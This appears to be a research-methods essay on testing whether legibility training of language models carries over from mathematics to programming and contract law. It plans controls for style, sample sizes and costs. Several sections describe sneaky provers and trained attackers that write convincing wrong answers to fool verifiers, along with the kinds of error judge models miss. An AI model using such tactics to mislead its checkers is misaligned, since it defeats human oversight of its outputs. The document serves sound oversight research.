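| Apply the trained model's style to opinions known to be wrong | The false acceptance rate stays the same | The false acceptance rate rises if the style is persuasive |
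| Match the opinions for length and format | Most of the gain remains | The gain shrinks or disappears |

When the control's opinions are rewritten in the trained model's style, the rewriter must not correct mistakes or add quotations that the control left out. Lawyers can compare lists of the claims before and after, but they may miss smaller changes. *RATE* (2024), which introduces a method for measuring how one feature of a text affects an automated score, suggests a further check. A model might rewrite a negative film review as a positive one and then make it negative again. If the scores don't return to their original values, the rewriting changed something besides the sentiment. Researchers could put the control's opinions into the trained model's style and back again, then have different people judge each rewritten version. Any flaws introduced by rewriting would then affect both.

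If a gain survives rewriting the trained model's opinions in a plain style, it doesn't depend on headings or an authoritative tone. It could still come from persuasion, because an invented court decision can be convincing in any style. This is a serious concern because the explanations in Cai and colleagues' study misled judges without special rhetoric. Researchers should therefore check that people reject more of the rewritten wrong opinions, as well as that balanced accuracy stays high.

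One control takes legal opinions that lawyers have already labelled wrong and rewrites them in the trained model's style. One group of people judges the originals and another judges the rewritten versions. If people accept 30% of the originals and 40% of the rewritten versions, the style is persuasive. The lawyers should confirm that the rewritten versions still contain the errors. Researchers should also restyle some right opinions, because otherwise the style would reveal which opinions were wrong.

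Length and formatting tend to vary together, so matching responses on only one can mislead. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons of chatbot responses in French. The estimated association between formatting and votes fell from 20.4% to 11.0% once the analysis accounted for length and language.

Cutting text to a target length can also remove content. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes shortening long responses to match a set with a median of 143 characters. The share of responses with hedges fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with clarifying questions fell from 33.7% to 8.7%. A legal opinion shortened this way could lose the caveat that would alert a reader to a problem. Asking both models for opinions of the same length from the start would be safer.

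Another option is to adjust for style statistically. *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of models based on clinicians' preferences, adjusts for length, headers, lists, bold text and citations. Adjusting for citations would be a mistake in a legibility test, because a citation may allow a reader to check a claim.

### Clear structure as part of checkability

These controls may remove part of what they are meant to measure. People may find a faulty step faster in a list that isolates it than in a dense paragraph that makes the same claims. The better results with Zhou and colleagues' interactive formats support this, but those formats also added a summary of the problem's figures, so layout may not explain the whole improvement.

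The objection is correct that a plain rewrite can understate the gain. Researchers can measure the size of this understatement by combining each kind of content with each style. The table gives invented balanced accuracies for the four versions.

| | Plain style | Trained model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Control model's content | 60% | 63% |
| Trained model's content | 66% | 72% |

The full gain is 12 points. The trained model's content alone adds 6 points, and its style alone adds 3. The remaining 3 points appear only when the two are combined, perhaps because people notice a quotation from the contract only when it has its own line. A study that removed all the style would find only 6 of the 12 points.

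Researchers should count the extra 6 points as better checkability if the trained model's style helps people reject more wrong opinions without rejecting more right ones. If people accept more opinions of both kinds, the points come from persuasion, even though balanced accuracy went up.

Testing all four versions in both mathematics and contract law would show whether numbered steps and similar habits are useful in both fields. If the trained model's style helped people catch errors in mathematics but led them to accept more wrong contract opinions, the habit would have carried over to law without its benefit.

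## Testing checkers with deliberately wrong outputs outside mathematics

Suppose a legibility-trained model tries to write correct contract opinions, and people reject 95 of the 100 it gets wrong. That is good enough for everyday use as long as the model keeps making the same kinds of mistake, but it doesn't establish soundness, which requires checkers to reject wrong opinions written to convince them. If most of the 100 relied on the wrong clause, a reader who compares clause numbers would catch nearly all of them, but might still accept an opinion that quotes the right clause and misreads it. Testing soundness therefore requires a sneaky prover or some other source of convincing errors.

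The theory of learned verifiers has the same gap. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that a verifier can learn to find the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning. But the basic guarantee covers only reasoning drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, and reasoning written to fool the verifier will come from a different one.

Ordinary mistakes still matter, because they show how often checkers go wrong in practice. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a study of how the wording of software tools' output affects verifiers, tests deliberate and ordinary mistakes separately. The researchers wrote one false answer for each case and showed it to the verifiers with clear and with misleading tool output, so only the wording could change the verdict. They then measured how often verifiers accepted false answers that AI agents had written.

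### Attacks on the mathematics verifiers

As legibility training went on, the sneaky prover needed more steps in each round to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. This may have been because the verifier was improving, but the sneaky and helpful provers were the same model in two roles, so training in one role could have interfered with the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate models only to attack the verifier, and counted the training steps until the verifier failed.

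| Attacker's reward | The verifier has failed when |
|---|---|
| The main training reward, which puts convincing the verifier first | 95% of the attacker's solutions are wrong, and the wrong ones score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones |
| The stricter reward, which pays the verifier's score only for wrong solutions | The same |
| The verifier's score alone | Fewer than 20% of the attacker's solutions are correct |

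Attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to beat. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute. When it had a thousandth, attackers with the main reward or the score-only reward kept succeeding until round 4.

These step counts measure how much effort an attack takes. An attack that fails within 8,000 steps might succeed with more, and Kirchner and colleagues call their tests "far from complete". Resistance to one attack also didn't guarantee resistance to another. Verifiers trained only against provers that maximised the score only sometimes became harder to beat with the other two rewards.

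A solution that fools a small verifier won't necessarily fool a person. In one wrong solution from a late round, a man burns five logs a day from 1 November to 28 February. The solution calculates the number of days as 28 − 11 = 14, which most adults would reject at once. In another, two people have 1,150 square feet to paint and each gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons when three would do. A hurried reader could easily miss that error. The verifier gave both solutions high scores, so a prover trained against a small verifier may be a poor test of human checkers.

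### Recognising the author instead of the error

A verifier that has learned to tell which prover wrote a solution, rather than whether the solution is correct, would accept a wrong solution written in the helpful prover's style.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the styles differed enough for this by training a very small model, a discriminator, to guess which prover had written each solution. They trained a new one for every 400 steps of the prover's training. A model that small probably can't check the mathematics, so if it guesses well, the two provers must differ in superficial ways. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Even with the main reward, the score was close to 1 by the end of the first round, though it fell to about 0.5 in the last.

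The provers' styles need to be checked again in each new domain, because they could differ there even if they are indistinguishable in mathematics. A sneaky prover writing about contracts might avoid quoting the contract, since a quotation could expose the error. A verifier that rejected every opinion without quotations would then look reliable until an attacker quoted selectively.

The discriminator shows only that a verifier could rely on style. To find out whether it does, researchers can test the verifier on the helpful prover's accidental errors and the sneaky prover's accidental right answers. If a verifier rejected 90% of the sneaky prover's wrong opinions but only 50% of the helpful prover's, and also rejected 70% of the sneaky prover's right opinions, its verdicts would depend heavily on which prover wrote the opinion.

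Errors that people write can also leave traces. For the science questions in FindTheFlaws, experts revised most drafts of the flawed solutions, but Recchia and colleagues report revisions to only 45 of the 191 correct solutions marked reliable, so a checker could do well by noticing signs of human editing. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows how to control for this. The study planted single errors in copies of correct records of AI agents' work with patient data, and made harmless edits, such as reordering fields, to 60 other copies. The harmless edits had little effect on the judge models' verdicts. In a contract experiment, experts should edit the correct opinions as heavily as the wrong ones.

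### Producing outputs known to be wrong

Without an answer key, researchers can't reward a sneaky prover for being wrong or confirm that it was. Telling a model to answer incorrectly doesn't ensure that it will. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that models instructed to give false answers failed to do so on 29–41% of items, depending on the model's size. If researchers counted those answers as wrong, a checker who correctly accepted them would appear to have been fooled.

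The score-only attack avoids part of the problem because its reward doesn't require an answer key. Researchers could train a model to convince a contract verifier, then have lawyers grade a sample of its highest-scoring opinions. However, some of those opinions would probably be right, and the lawyers would have to determine which ones.

Experts who write deliberately wrong outputs can control where an error is and how subtle it is, but some questions don't allow a convincing one. Recchia and colleagues changed the answer options for 19 science questions, most often because their experts couldn't otherwise construct an adequate argument for a wrong answer. Such changes make the test harder for checkers than the original questions would have been.

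In law and medicine, researchers could use exam questions and tell the sneaky prover the correct answer so that it can avoid it, as Kim and Lee did in mathematics. *MedErrBench* (2026) instead specifies the wrong answer. It turns each exam question into two versions of a clinical note, one containing the correct option and the other a plausible incorrect one. This method produces many errors with little effort, but they are errors only if the exam's answer key is right, and the clinicians in FindTheFlaws often disagreed with the key.

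A model can plant the errors if experts then confirm that each one makes the output unsafe to rely on. Some check on planted errors is necessary even in mathematics, where four of the 95 corrupted solutions that Recchia and colleagues kept still reached the right answer. Requiring each error to change the conclusion, however, would exclude some serious ones. For example, an agent might order a drug without the required blood test, and the order might happen to be correct. In about three quarters of Ghafouri's 416 faulty records, the error left the final answer unchanged, and the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 records with a skipped laboratory check.

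Experts overlook errors too, so the supposedly correct outputs also need review. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts re-examined 124 sections of chatbot answers about health, all chosen because a model judge's verdict differed from the existing label. The experts found errors in 78% of the sections that had been labelled correct but flagged by the judge. The rate among all sections labelled correct would be much lower, because the study re-examined only those where the verdict and label differed.

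### Tasks with several acceptable answers

Telling a sneaky prover to avoid the known answer ensures a wrong output only if every other answer is wrong. Suppose physiotherapy and a short course of painkillers are both acceptable for a patient's back pain. A prover told to avoid physiotherapy could recommend the painkillers and be rewarded as if that answer were wrong. Researchers could instead give the prover an unacceptable treatment to defend.

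| Remedy | What it can cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written errors | False facts, misread clauses and missing counterarguments, whatever the conclusion | Errors the experts don't think of |
| A known answer to avoid | Tasks for which experts can list every acceptable answer | Errors in the support for an acceptable answer |
| Expert confirmation that the conclusion changes | Conclusions that no expert on a panel would defend | Disputed conclusions, and acceptable ones with bad support |

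Expert-written errors are the best choice for a legal memo or a research plan, because experts can introduce flaws into the argument without deciding which conclusion is best. Some of these flaws should be omissions. Ghafouri cites earlier work in which model judges of clinical notes noticed added or altered content but detected omissions at close to chance.

Checkers also need to see whatever would reveal the error. Ghafouri's judges flagged 56% of the correct records when they saw only the task and the final answer, and they were no more likely to flag records with an error that left the answer unchanged. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved, they flagged these faulty records 81 percentage points more often than correct ones.

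### Deliberately wrong answers to science questions

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports a small soundness test on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The method, prover-verifier deliberation, involves no training. The prover gives an answer and a list of supporting claims. The verifier can accept, reject, or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds.

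In both tests, the researchers gave the prover the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. In the "strategic" test, they also told it that the verifier was a smaller model. The 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from the counts.

| Test | Wrong answers accepted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 12 of 198 | 6.1% | 3.5–10.3% |
| Strategic | 18 of 198 | 9.1% | 5.8–13.9% |

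The difference between the tests could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). In ordinary runs, where the prover defended the answer it thought was right, the verifier, Haiku, accepted 101 of 151 right answers without the prover changing them, so it wasn't rejecting everything.

In those ordinary runs, it also accepted 7 of 47 wrong answers, or 15%. The honest mistakes may have been more convincing than the deliberate ones, but with only 47 cases, the interval runs from about 7% to 28%. The questions also differed, since the honest mistakes came from questions Sonnet found hard, while the deliberate errors covered all 198, including easy ones where no wrong option may be defensible. Comparing the two kinds of error on the same 47 questions would be fairer.

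### When the verifier knows enough

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) introduced prover-verifier deliberation and distinguished errors of reasoning from errors of fact. A verifier that checks how one step follows from another can catch a wrong sign in a chemistry calculation without having the answer. To catch a false statement of fact, it usually needs some knowledge of the subject.

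They support this with results from GPT-5.4-mini, which verified the answers of the larger GPT-5.4. In chemistry, the answers it accepted without revision were 46 percentage points more accurate than the rest, compared with 10 points in physics. But the reported percentages imply that in chemistry it accepted only about 15 of 57 right answers and none of 36 wrong ones, so it was very strict. Physics had only about four wrong answers to catch. The contrast is therefore weak evidence about the verifier's knowledge.

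Humanity's Last Exam has harder questions and gives clearer evidence. The table shows how often verifiers in ordinary runs accepted the prover's initial answer without revision.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
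| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that it challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. Gemini accepted slightly more wrong answers than Haiku did, but it accepted right answers about twice as often as wrong ones.

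A contract experiment should first test whether checkers can tell right opinions from wrong ones when nobody is trying to fool them. If they can't, a test with a sneaky prover will reveal little about legibility.

### What a low acceptance rate can show

The confidence intervals for the GPQA tests cover the uncertainty from having only 198 questions but not, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, from other ways of arguing for a wrong answer. A prover trained for thousands of steps against Haiku might succeed far more often than one that only followed instructions. The measured rates therefore give a rough minimum, but no maximum, for how often the best possible attack would succeed.

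A checker can look almost perfect if the adversary never produces the kinds of errors that the checker misses. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested models on planted errors in medical physics calculations, most of them large. For one group of models, most misses came from errors that changed which quantity the result reported. Without those items, the models caught at least 99.3% of the remaining wrong results.

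An average across all kinds of error can hide the kinds that judges often miss. When Ghafouri's judges had the full record, they flagged records with errors in patients, doses, units or codes 83 to 93 percentage points more often than the correct originals. For values that the agent had misreported, the difference was only 45 points. An attacker would choose the kind of error that judges miss most, so researchers should report the result for each kind. They should also read the judges' explanations. In nine of 40 sampled verdicts of "safe", the judge acknowledged in its explanation that a reported value contradicted the patient's data.

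Researchers can check whether a sneaky prover is too weak by comparing how often people accept its deliberate errors and a model's accidental errors on the same questions. If people accept 20% of the accidental errors but only 10% of the deliberate ones, the deliberate errors don't test them properly. Researchers can also give the sneaky prover more training, or more attempts to choose from, until the acceptance rate stops rising.

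A guarantee against every prover strategy requires checks that work whatever the prover writes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks at least one, checking a random requirement has at least a 1% chance of finding a problem, however persuasive the prover's argument is. If people carry out each check correctly 90% of the time, a schedule must pass 332 random checks before the chance of accepting a bad one falls below 5%, so going through the whole list would be quicker.

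A legal opinion has no complete list of requirements. A reader could check a random sample of its citations, which would limit how many invented cases could go undetected. But checking citations, however many, would not reveal a missing counterargument.

### A proposed comparison with people

No people took part in the GPQA tests. Zhang and colleagues propose a human study in which reviewers judge the same claims in one of three ways:

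- They review the whole argument at once.
- They make a series of smaller checks, using a fixed and indexed set of evidence.
- They make the same smaller checks, but the model supplies the evidence on request.

Everyone would have the same tools, source records and total time, including the time spent choosing questions and finding evidence. The researchers would assign people at random within groups of similar expertise. Comparing the whole review with smaller checks that use fixed evidence would show whether splitting up the work helps. Comparing those checks with smaller checks in which people can request evidence would show whether requesting it adds anything. The researchers would also record which checks people made and why they stopped.

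Using several small checks instead of one large one may lead to accepting fewer wrong answers but rejecting more right ones, because a right answer has to pass every check. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the multiplication of two large matrices, using assumed rates of human error. Replacing one full calculation with five random checks lowers the maximum chance of accepting a wrong result from 6.2% to 3.3%, but also lowers the minimum chance of accepting a right one from 93.8% to 91.1%.

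Researchers could adapt the design to test legibility by giving reviewers contract opinions from the legibility-trained model and the control, half of them containing errors written by lawyers. If the trained model's opinions were easier to check only when people reviewed them whole, a checklist might provide most of the same benefit as the training. Requests for evidence would need particular care, because a sneaky prover could use each reply to steer the reviewer away from the error.

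## Sample size, cost and interpretation of a combined study

Researchers could combine these tests in one experiment with three trained models and three domains. The plan below is illustrative, and researchers would need a pilot to replace several of its assumed figures.

### The plan

Researchers train three models from the same pretrained model: one for legibility on mathematics problems (the legibility model), one for correctness on the same problems (the control), and one for legibility on programming problems (the programming model). They also rewrite the control's outputs in the legibility model's style, which provides a style-only control without further training.

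| Domain | Outputs that people check | Time per output | What settles correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (labelled) | Legibility model, control | 45 seconds | Answer key |
| Programming (hidden-label) | Legibility model, control, restyled control, programming model | 3 minutes | Tests hidden from the first two models |
| Contracts (expert-labelled) | Legibility model, control, restyled control | 5 minutes | Lawyers' labels |

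Each of the nine sets of outputs goes to a different group of people. Researchers assign people to the groups at random from one pool of adults who have taken an introductory programming course but have no legal training, so a difference between domains is unlikely to come from a difference between the people who checked the outputs.

Each person judges 40 outputs in random order. Twenty are correct, ten contain the model's own mistakes, and ten contain errors that experts planted. The experts plant the same errors in every model's outputs and make harmless edits to the correct ones. For contracts, people also see the contract and the sources that the opinion cites. They know that about half the outputs are wrong, but they don't know which model wrote them.

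The researchers fix the models, prompts and analysis before the lawyers start labelling. The lawyers don't know which model wrote each opinion.

### How many judgements each group needs

Suppose people judge the control's outputs with 70% accuracy, and researchers want to detect a rise to 75%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of judgements per group, which Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give along with many variants, is

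m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)²

With P₁ = 0.70 and P₂ = 0.75, m is about 1,250.

This assumes that every judgement is independent, as if 1,250 people each judged one output. Forty judgements by one person give researchers less information than forty by different people. If each person makes n judgements, researchers multiply m by the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from differences between people. With n = 40 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 2.95, so each group needs about 3,700 judgements, or 92 people.

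The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, and it strongly affects the required sample size. At 0.10, each group would need 153 people. Rutterford and colleagues recommend accounting for this uncertainty, for example by estimating the correlation in a pilot.

Asking each person for fewer judgements reduces the total number needed. With 20 judgements each, a group needs 122 people but only about 2,400 judgements in total. That may be the better choice for contracts, where each judgement takes minutes.

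The plan has separate groups judge the legibility model and the control, so that trust in one model can't carry over to the other. A cheaper design would have each person judge 20 outputs from each model, much as Kirchner and colleagues had each contractor judge several models. This would largely cancel out differences in skill between people, so about 60 people could be enough instead of 184.

### Why repeated outputs need another correction

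If all 92 people in a group judged the same 40 outputs, the result would depend heavily on which 40 were chosen. Some errors are easier to spot than others, so a group that happened to get the easy ones would score well however many people it contained.

Recchia and colleagues measured variation between people and between questions when 106 people researched 48 questions. The questions differed much more than the people did, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the study's scale for confidence in the right answer. Part of that gap probably arose because people tended to believe GPT-4, which made the questions it got wrong much harder. A fixed mix of right and wrong outputs removes that part, but outputs will still differ in difficulty.

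If r people judge each output, and ρₒ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between outputs, the design effect becomes approximately

1 + (n − 1)ρ + (r − 1)ρₒ

The table assumes that ρₒ is 0.10 and that each person still makes 40 judgements. The last column applies when both groups judge outputs on the same questions, so outputs that are hard to judge in one group tend to be hard to judge in the other (a correlation of 0.5).

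| Outputs per group | People per group, unrelated difficulty | People per group, related difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 100 | No number is enough | 236 |
| 200 | 236 | 129 |
| 400 | 129 | 105 |
| 800 | 105 | 96 |

With 40 outputs of unrelated difficulty, even an unlimited number of people would give only about a 35% chance of detecting the rise. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, describe the same limit in psychology experiments, where no number of participants may be enough if there are too few test items. They recommend estimating power by simulation, using data from an earlier study or a pilot. Their rule of 1,600 observations per condition was for reaction times and would be far too low here.

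The plan therefore uses 400 outputs and 129 people per group, so about 13 people judge each output. The larger of the two figures for 400 outputs is safer because the models will often make their own mistakes on different questions. Nine groups require 1,161 people and about 46,000 judgements.

### Comparing gains between domains

Each group is large enough to detect a 5-point gain in one domain. To claim that the gain is smaller for contracts than for programming, researchers have to compare two gains, each of which is a difference between two groups. In the plan, the standard error is about 1.8 points for a single gain and about 2.5 points for the difference between two gains.

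To find out whether a 5-point gain disappears completely, researchers would therefore need twice as many people and outputs in each of the four groups. They would need many more if the gain only shrank. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calculates that detecting a 70% drop takes four times as many people per group. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that if the gain falls by half, the whole experiment has to be 16 times as large as one that measures a single gain. The plan would then need about 4,100 people for two domains instead of 258 for one.

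Researchers often mistakenly conclude that two gains differ because only one is statistically significant. Suppose the gain is 5 points in programming, which is significant, and 3 points in contracts, which isn't. These results don't show that legibility carried over to programming but not to contracts, because the gains differ by only 2 points, less than the standard error of the difference.

The transfer ratio will also be imprecise. If training on mathematics produced a 5-point gain in programming and training on programming produced a 10-point gain, the ratio's 95% interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

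### What two held-out domains can support

Adding people and outputs would make the result for contracts more precise, but researchers still wouldn't learn what would happen in medicine. A claim about tasks in general needs a sample of domains, and the plan has only two held-out domains. Suppose researchers measured the gains in programming and contracts perfectly and found 6 and 4 points. If they treated the two domains as a random sample, the 95% interval for the average gain across all domains would run from about −8 to 18 points. The domains also aren't a random sample, since researchers would choose ones they could score.

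Each model in the plan also comes from only one training run, and another run with the same settings might produce a more or less legible model. Training each model three times and dividing its 400 outputs among the three versions would at least reveal a large difference between runs. This would require no more judgements but would triple the cost of training.

### What the experiment would cost

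At these time limits, people would spend about 2,450 hours checking. If they earned $20 an hour, that would cost about $49,000.

The lawyers would cost more. If the two models are right 80% of the time, finding 100 wrong opinions from each would require grading about 1,000 opinions in total. With three lawyers each spending half an hour per opinion at $150 an hour, grading would cost $225,000. Using one lawyer per opinion would reduce this to $75,000 but leave more errors in the labels.

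Longer checks would also be expensive. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes of research, or roughly $89,000 for 106 people and 48 questions. At that rate, the contract judgements alone would cost about $270,000.

Lawyers could find wrong opinions faster by starting with those the model was least confident about, but they would leave out many confident mistakes, which may be the ones that readers miss. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* recommends sorting outputs by confidence, sampling at random within each level, and weighting the results by the size of each level. In its simulations with 200 human labels, the typical error in a model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points when larger levels received more labels and 4.6 points when every level received the same number.

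### Screening the plan with model checkers

Before recruiting people, researchers can run small models as checkers on every set of outputs. They can also include outputs from the starting model, a prompted model and a model trained on scrambled labels, which the plan leaves out to save money. If the checkers reject nearly all of the control's wrong opinions, the questions may be too easy. If the checkers can pick out the planted errors without seeing the question, the editing has probably left traces.

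Because model checkers and people agree only moderately, researchers shouldn't drop a condition just because the models show no gain.

Screening needs enough questions too. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that an evaluation with 198 questions and one answer per question can reliably detect only a difference of at least 13.2 points. Sampling ten answers per question lowers this to 7.5 points, but lowering it much further requires more questions. Several questions about the same contract also provide less information than the same number about different contracts. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

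### When model verdicts save human judgements

Researchers might also want a model to replace some of the lawyers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026) compares two ways of estimating how often a model is right. People can grade a random sample of its answers, or they can grade some answers to measure a judge model's error rates and have the judge grade the rest.

Let θ be the model's accuracy, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and α the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the judge's verdicts cost nothing, the number of human labels needed for direct grading, divided by the number needed to calibrate the judge, is

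η = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]²

Using the judge saves human labels only if η is above 1. In the study, eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The judge saved labels in only six of these pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

| Judge and model judged | Judge's accuracy | η |
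|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 1.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.25 |

The judges were almost equally accurate, but the second judge would need four times as many human labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 answered correctly about 80% of the time, so a judge could score well by accepting most of its answers, even if it couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

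The judge's verdicts also cost money. For the six pairs that saved labels, the judge became the cheaper option once a human label cost more than $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair. A lawyer's label in the plan costs $75, so the price of running the judge would hardly matter. The difficulty would be finding a judge that tells right contract opinions from wrong ones well enough. The study probably overstates the judges' savings, because it leaves out the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate them. It also simulated the audits and didn't test open-ended work.

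The same formula can be used to check whether a model checker could replace the people without legal training. If people accept half the outputs and the model's judgements match theirs 75% of the time, about the level found in mathematics, then s is 0.75, α is 0.25 and η is one third. Calibrating the model would then take three times as many human judgements as asking people directly. Using the model would reduce the number of human judgements needed only if agreement exceeded about 85%.

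Combining human and model judgements works better than choosing between them. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) analyse methods that use a small human sample to correct many model verdicts and give those verdicts less weight when they are uninformative. If the model agrees with humans 75% of the time, their formula implies that these methods reduce the number of human judgements needed by at most a quarter. They also prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of labels needed.

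Researchers would have to make the correction separately for each set of outputs. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 75% agreement can overrate one model by 25 points and underrate another by as much, so an uncorrected comparison could favour the wrong model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a statistical test that accounts for a judge's estimated error rates and keeps the risk of false alarms at the chosen level.

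A saving of a quarter is probably not worth the extra assumptions in a first experiment. The plan therefore uses people for every main comparison and lawyers for every contract label. Small models still check all the outputs, because this costs little and shows whether a gain appears with them but not with people.

### Readings to fix in advance

Researchers should write down what each result would mean before they collect any data. Otherwise, someone who finds a gain only on the models' own mistakes could decide afterwards that the planted errors were unrealistic.

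| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Gains in mathematics only | Training worked, but no gain of the size sought carried over, provided that the intervals elsewhere exclude one and the programming model shows a gain in programming |
| Gains for model checkers but not people | The outputs became easier for small models to check, but not for people |
| Higher acceptance of right and wrong outputs alike | The outputs became more persuasive, even if overall accuracy rose |
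| Gains equal to the restyled control's | Layout and phrasing can explain the gain, so rewriting might replace the training |
| Gains that vanish with planted errors | The legibility model's own mistakes are easier to catch, but its writing doesn't help people catch other errors |
| Gains that survive every test | Legibility carried over to these programming problems and contract questions, for similar people, errors and time limits |

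The results can differ between programming and contracts, and several results can occur together. If the restyled control shows the same gain, the gain in checkability may still be real, since layout can help people catch errors.

Some of these interpretations require larger effects than the plan was designed to detect. The difference between the legibility model and the restyled control is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. If both gained 10 points over the control, style would explain most of the gain. If the legibility model gained 5 points and the restyled control 3, researchers couldn't tell whether the content had contributed anything.

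The planted errors make up only a quarter of the judgements. If people accept 40% of the control's planted errors, the false acceptance rate has to fall by about 9 percentage points for researchers to detect the change reliably. The required fall is probably larger, because a person who accepts one wrong output tends to accept others too. Showing that a gain on ordinary mistakes disappears on planted errors takes still more data, because researchers have to compare the two gains. Researchers who care most about soundness should use more planted errors and fewer ordinary mistakes, which would also reduce the lawyers' work.

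### A null result or too little data

Suppose the legibility model's gain on contracts is 1 point. With 129 people per group, the 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points, which is evidence against the 5-point gain that researchers were looking for. With 30 people per group, it would run from about −5 to 7, which is compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a loss. Both results are "not significant", so researchers should report the interval.

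Label errors make the task harder because they shrink the measured gain. If 15% of the contract labels are wrong, a true gain of 5 points appears as 3.5, which lies inside the first interval. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude 3.5 would take about twice as much data.

Recchia and colleagues' experiment with online research produced an informative null result. They designed it to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points from GPT-4's research questions, but found no significant difference. The 95% interval, calculated from the reported spread of scores, runs from about 3 points worse to 1 point better, so a large benefit on the 48 questions they tested is very unlikely.

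A Bayesian analysis can also compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. *A lack of robust cross-domain structural priming effects* tested whether the structure of a mathematical expression influences the structure of the next sentence people produce. It found no reliable effect, and its Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. It still recommends more test items in future studies, because adding people eventually stops improving the chance of detecting a small effect.

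If the legibility model shows no gain in mathematics, even a precise null result on contracts is no evidence about transfer, because there was no gain to carry over.
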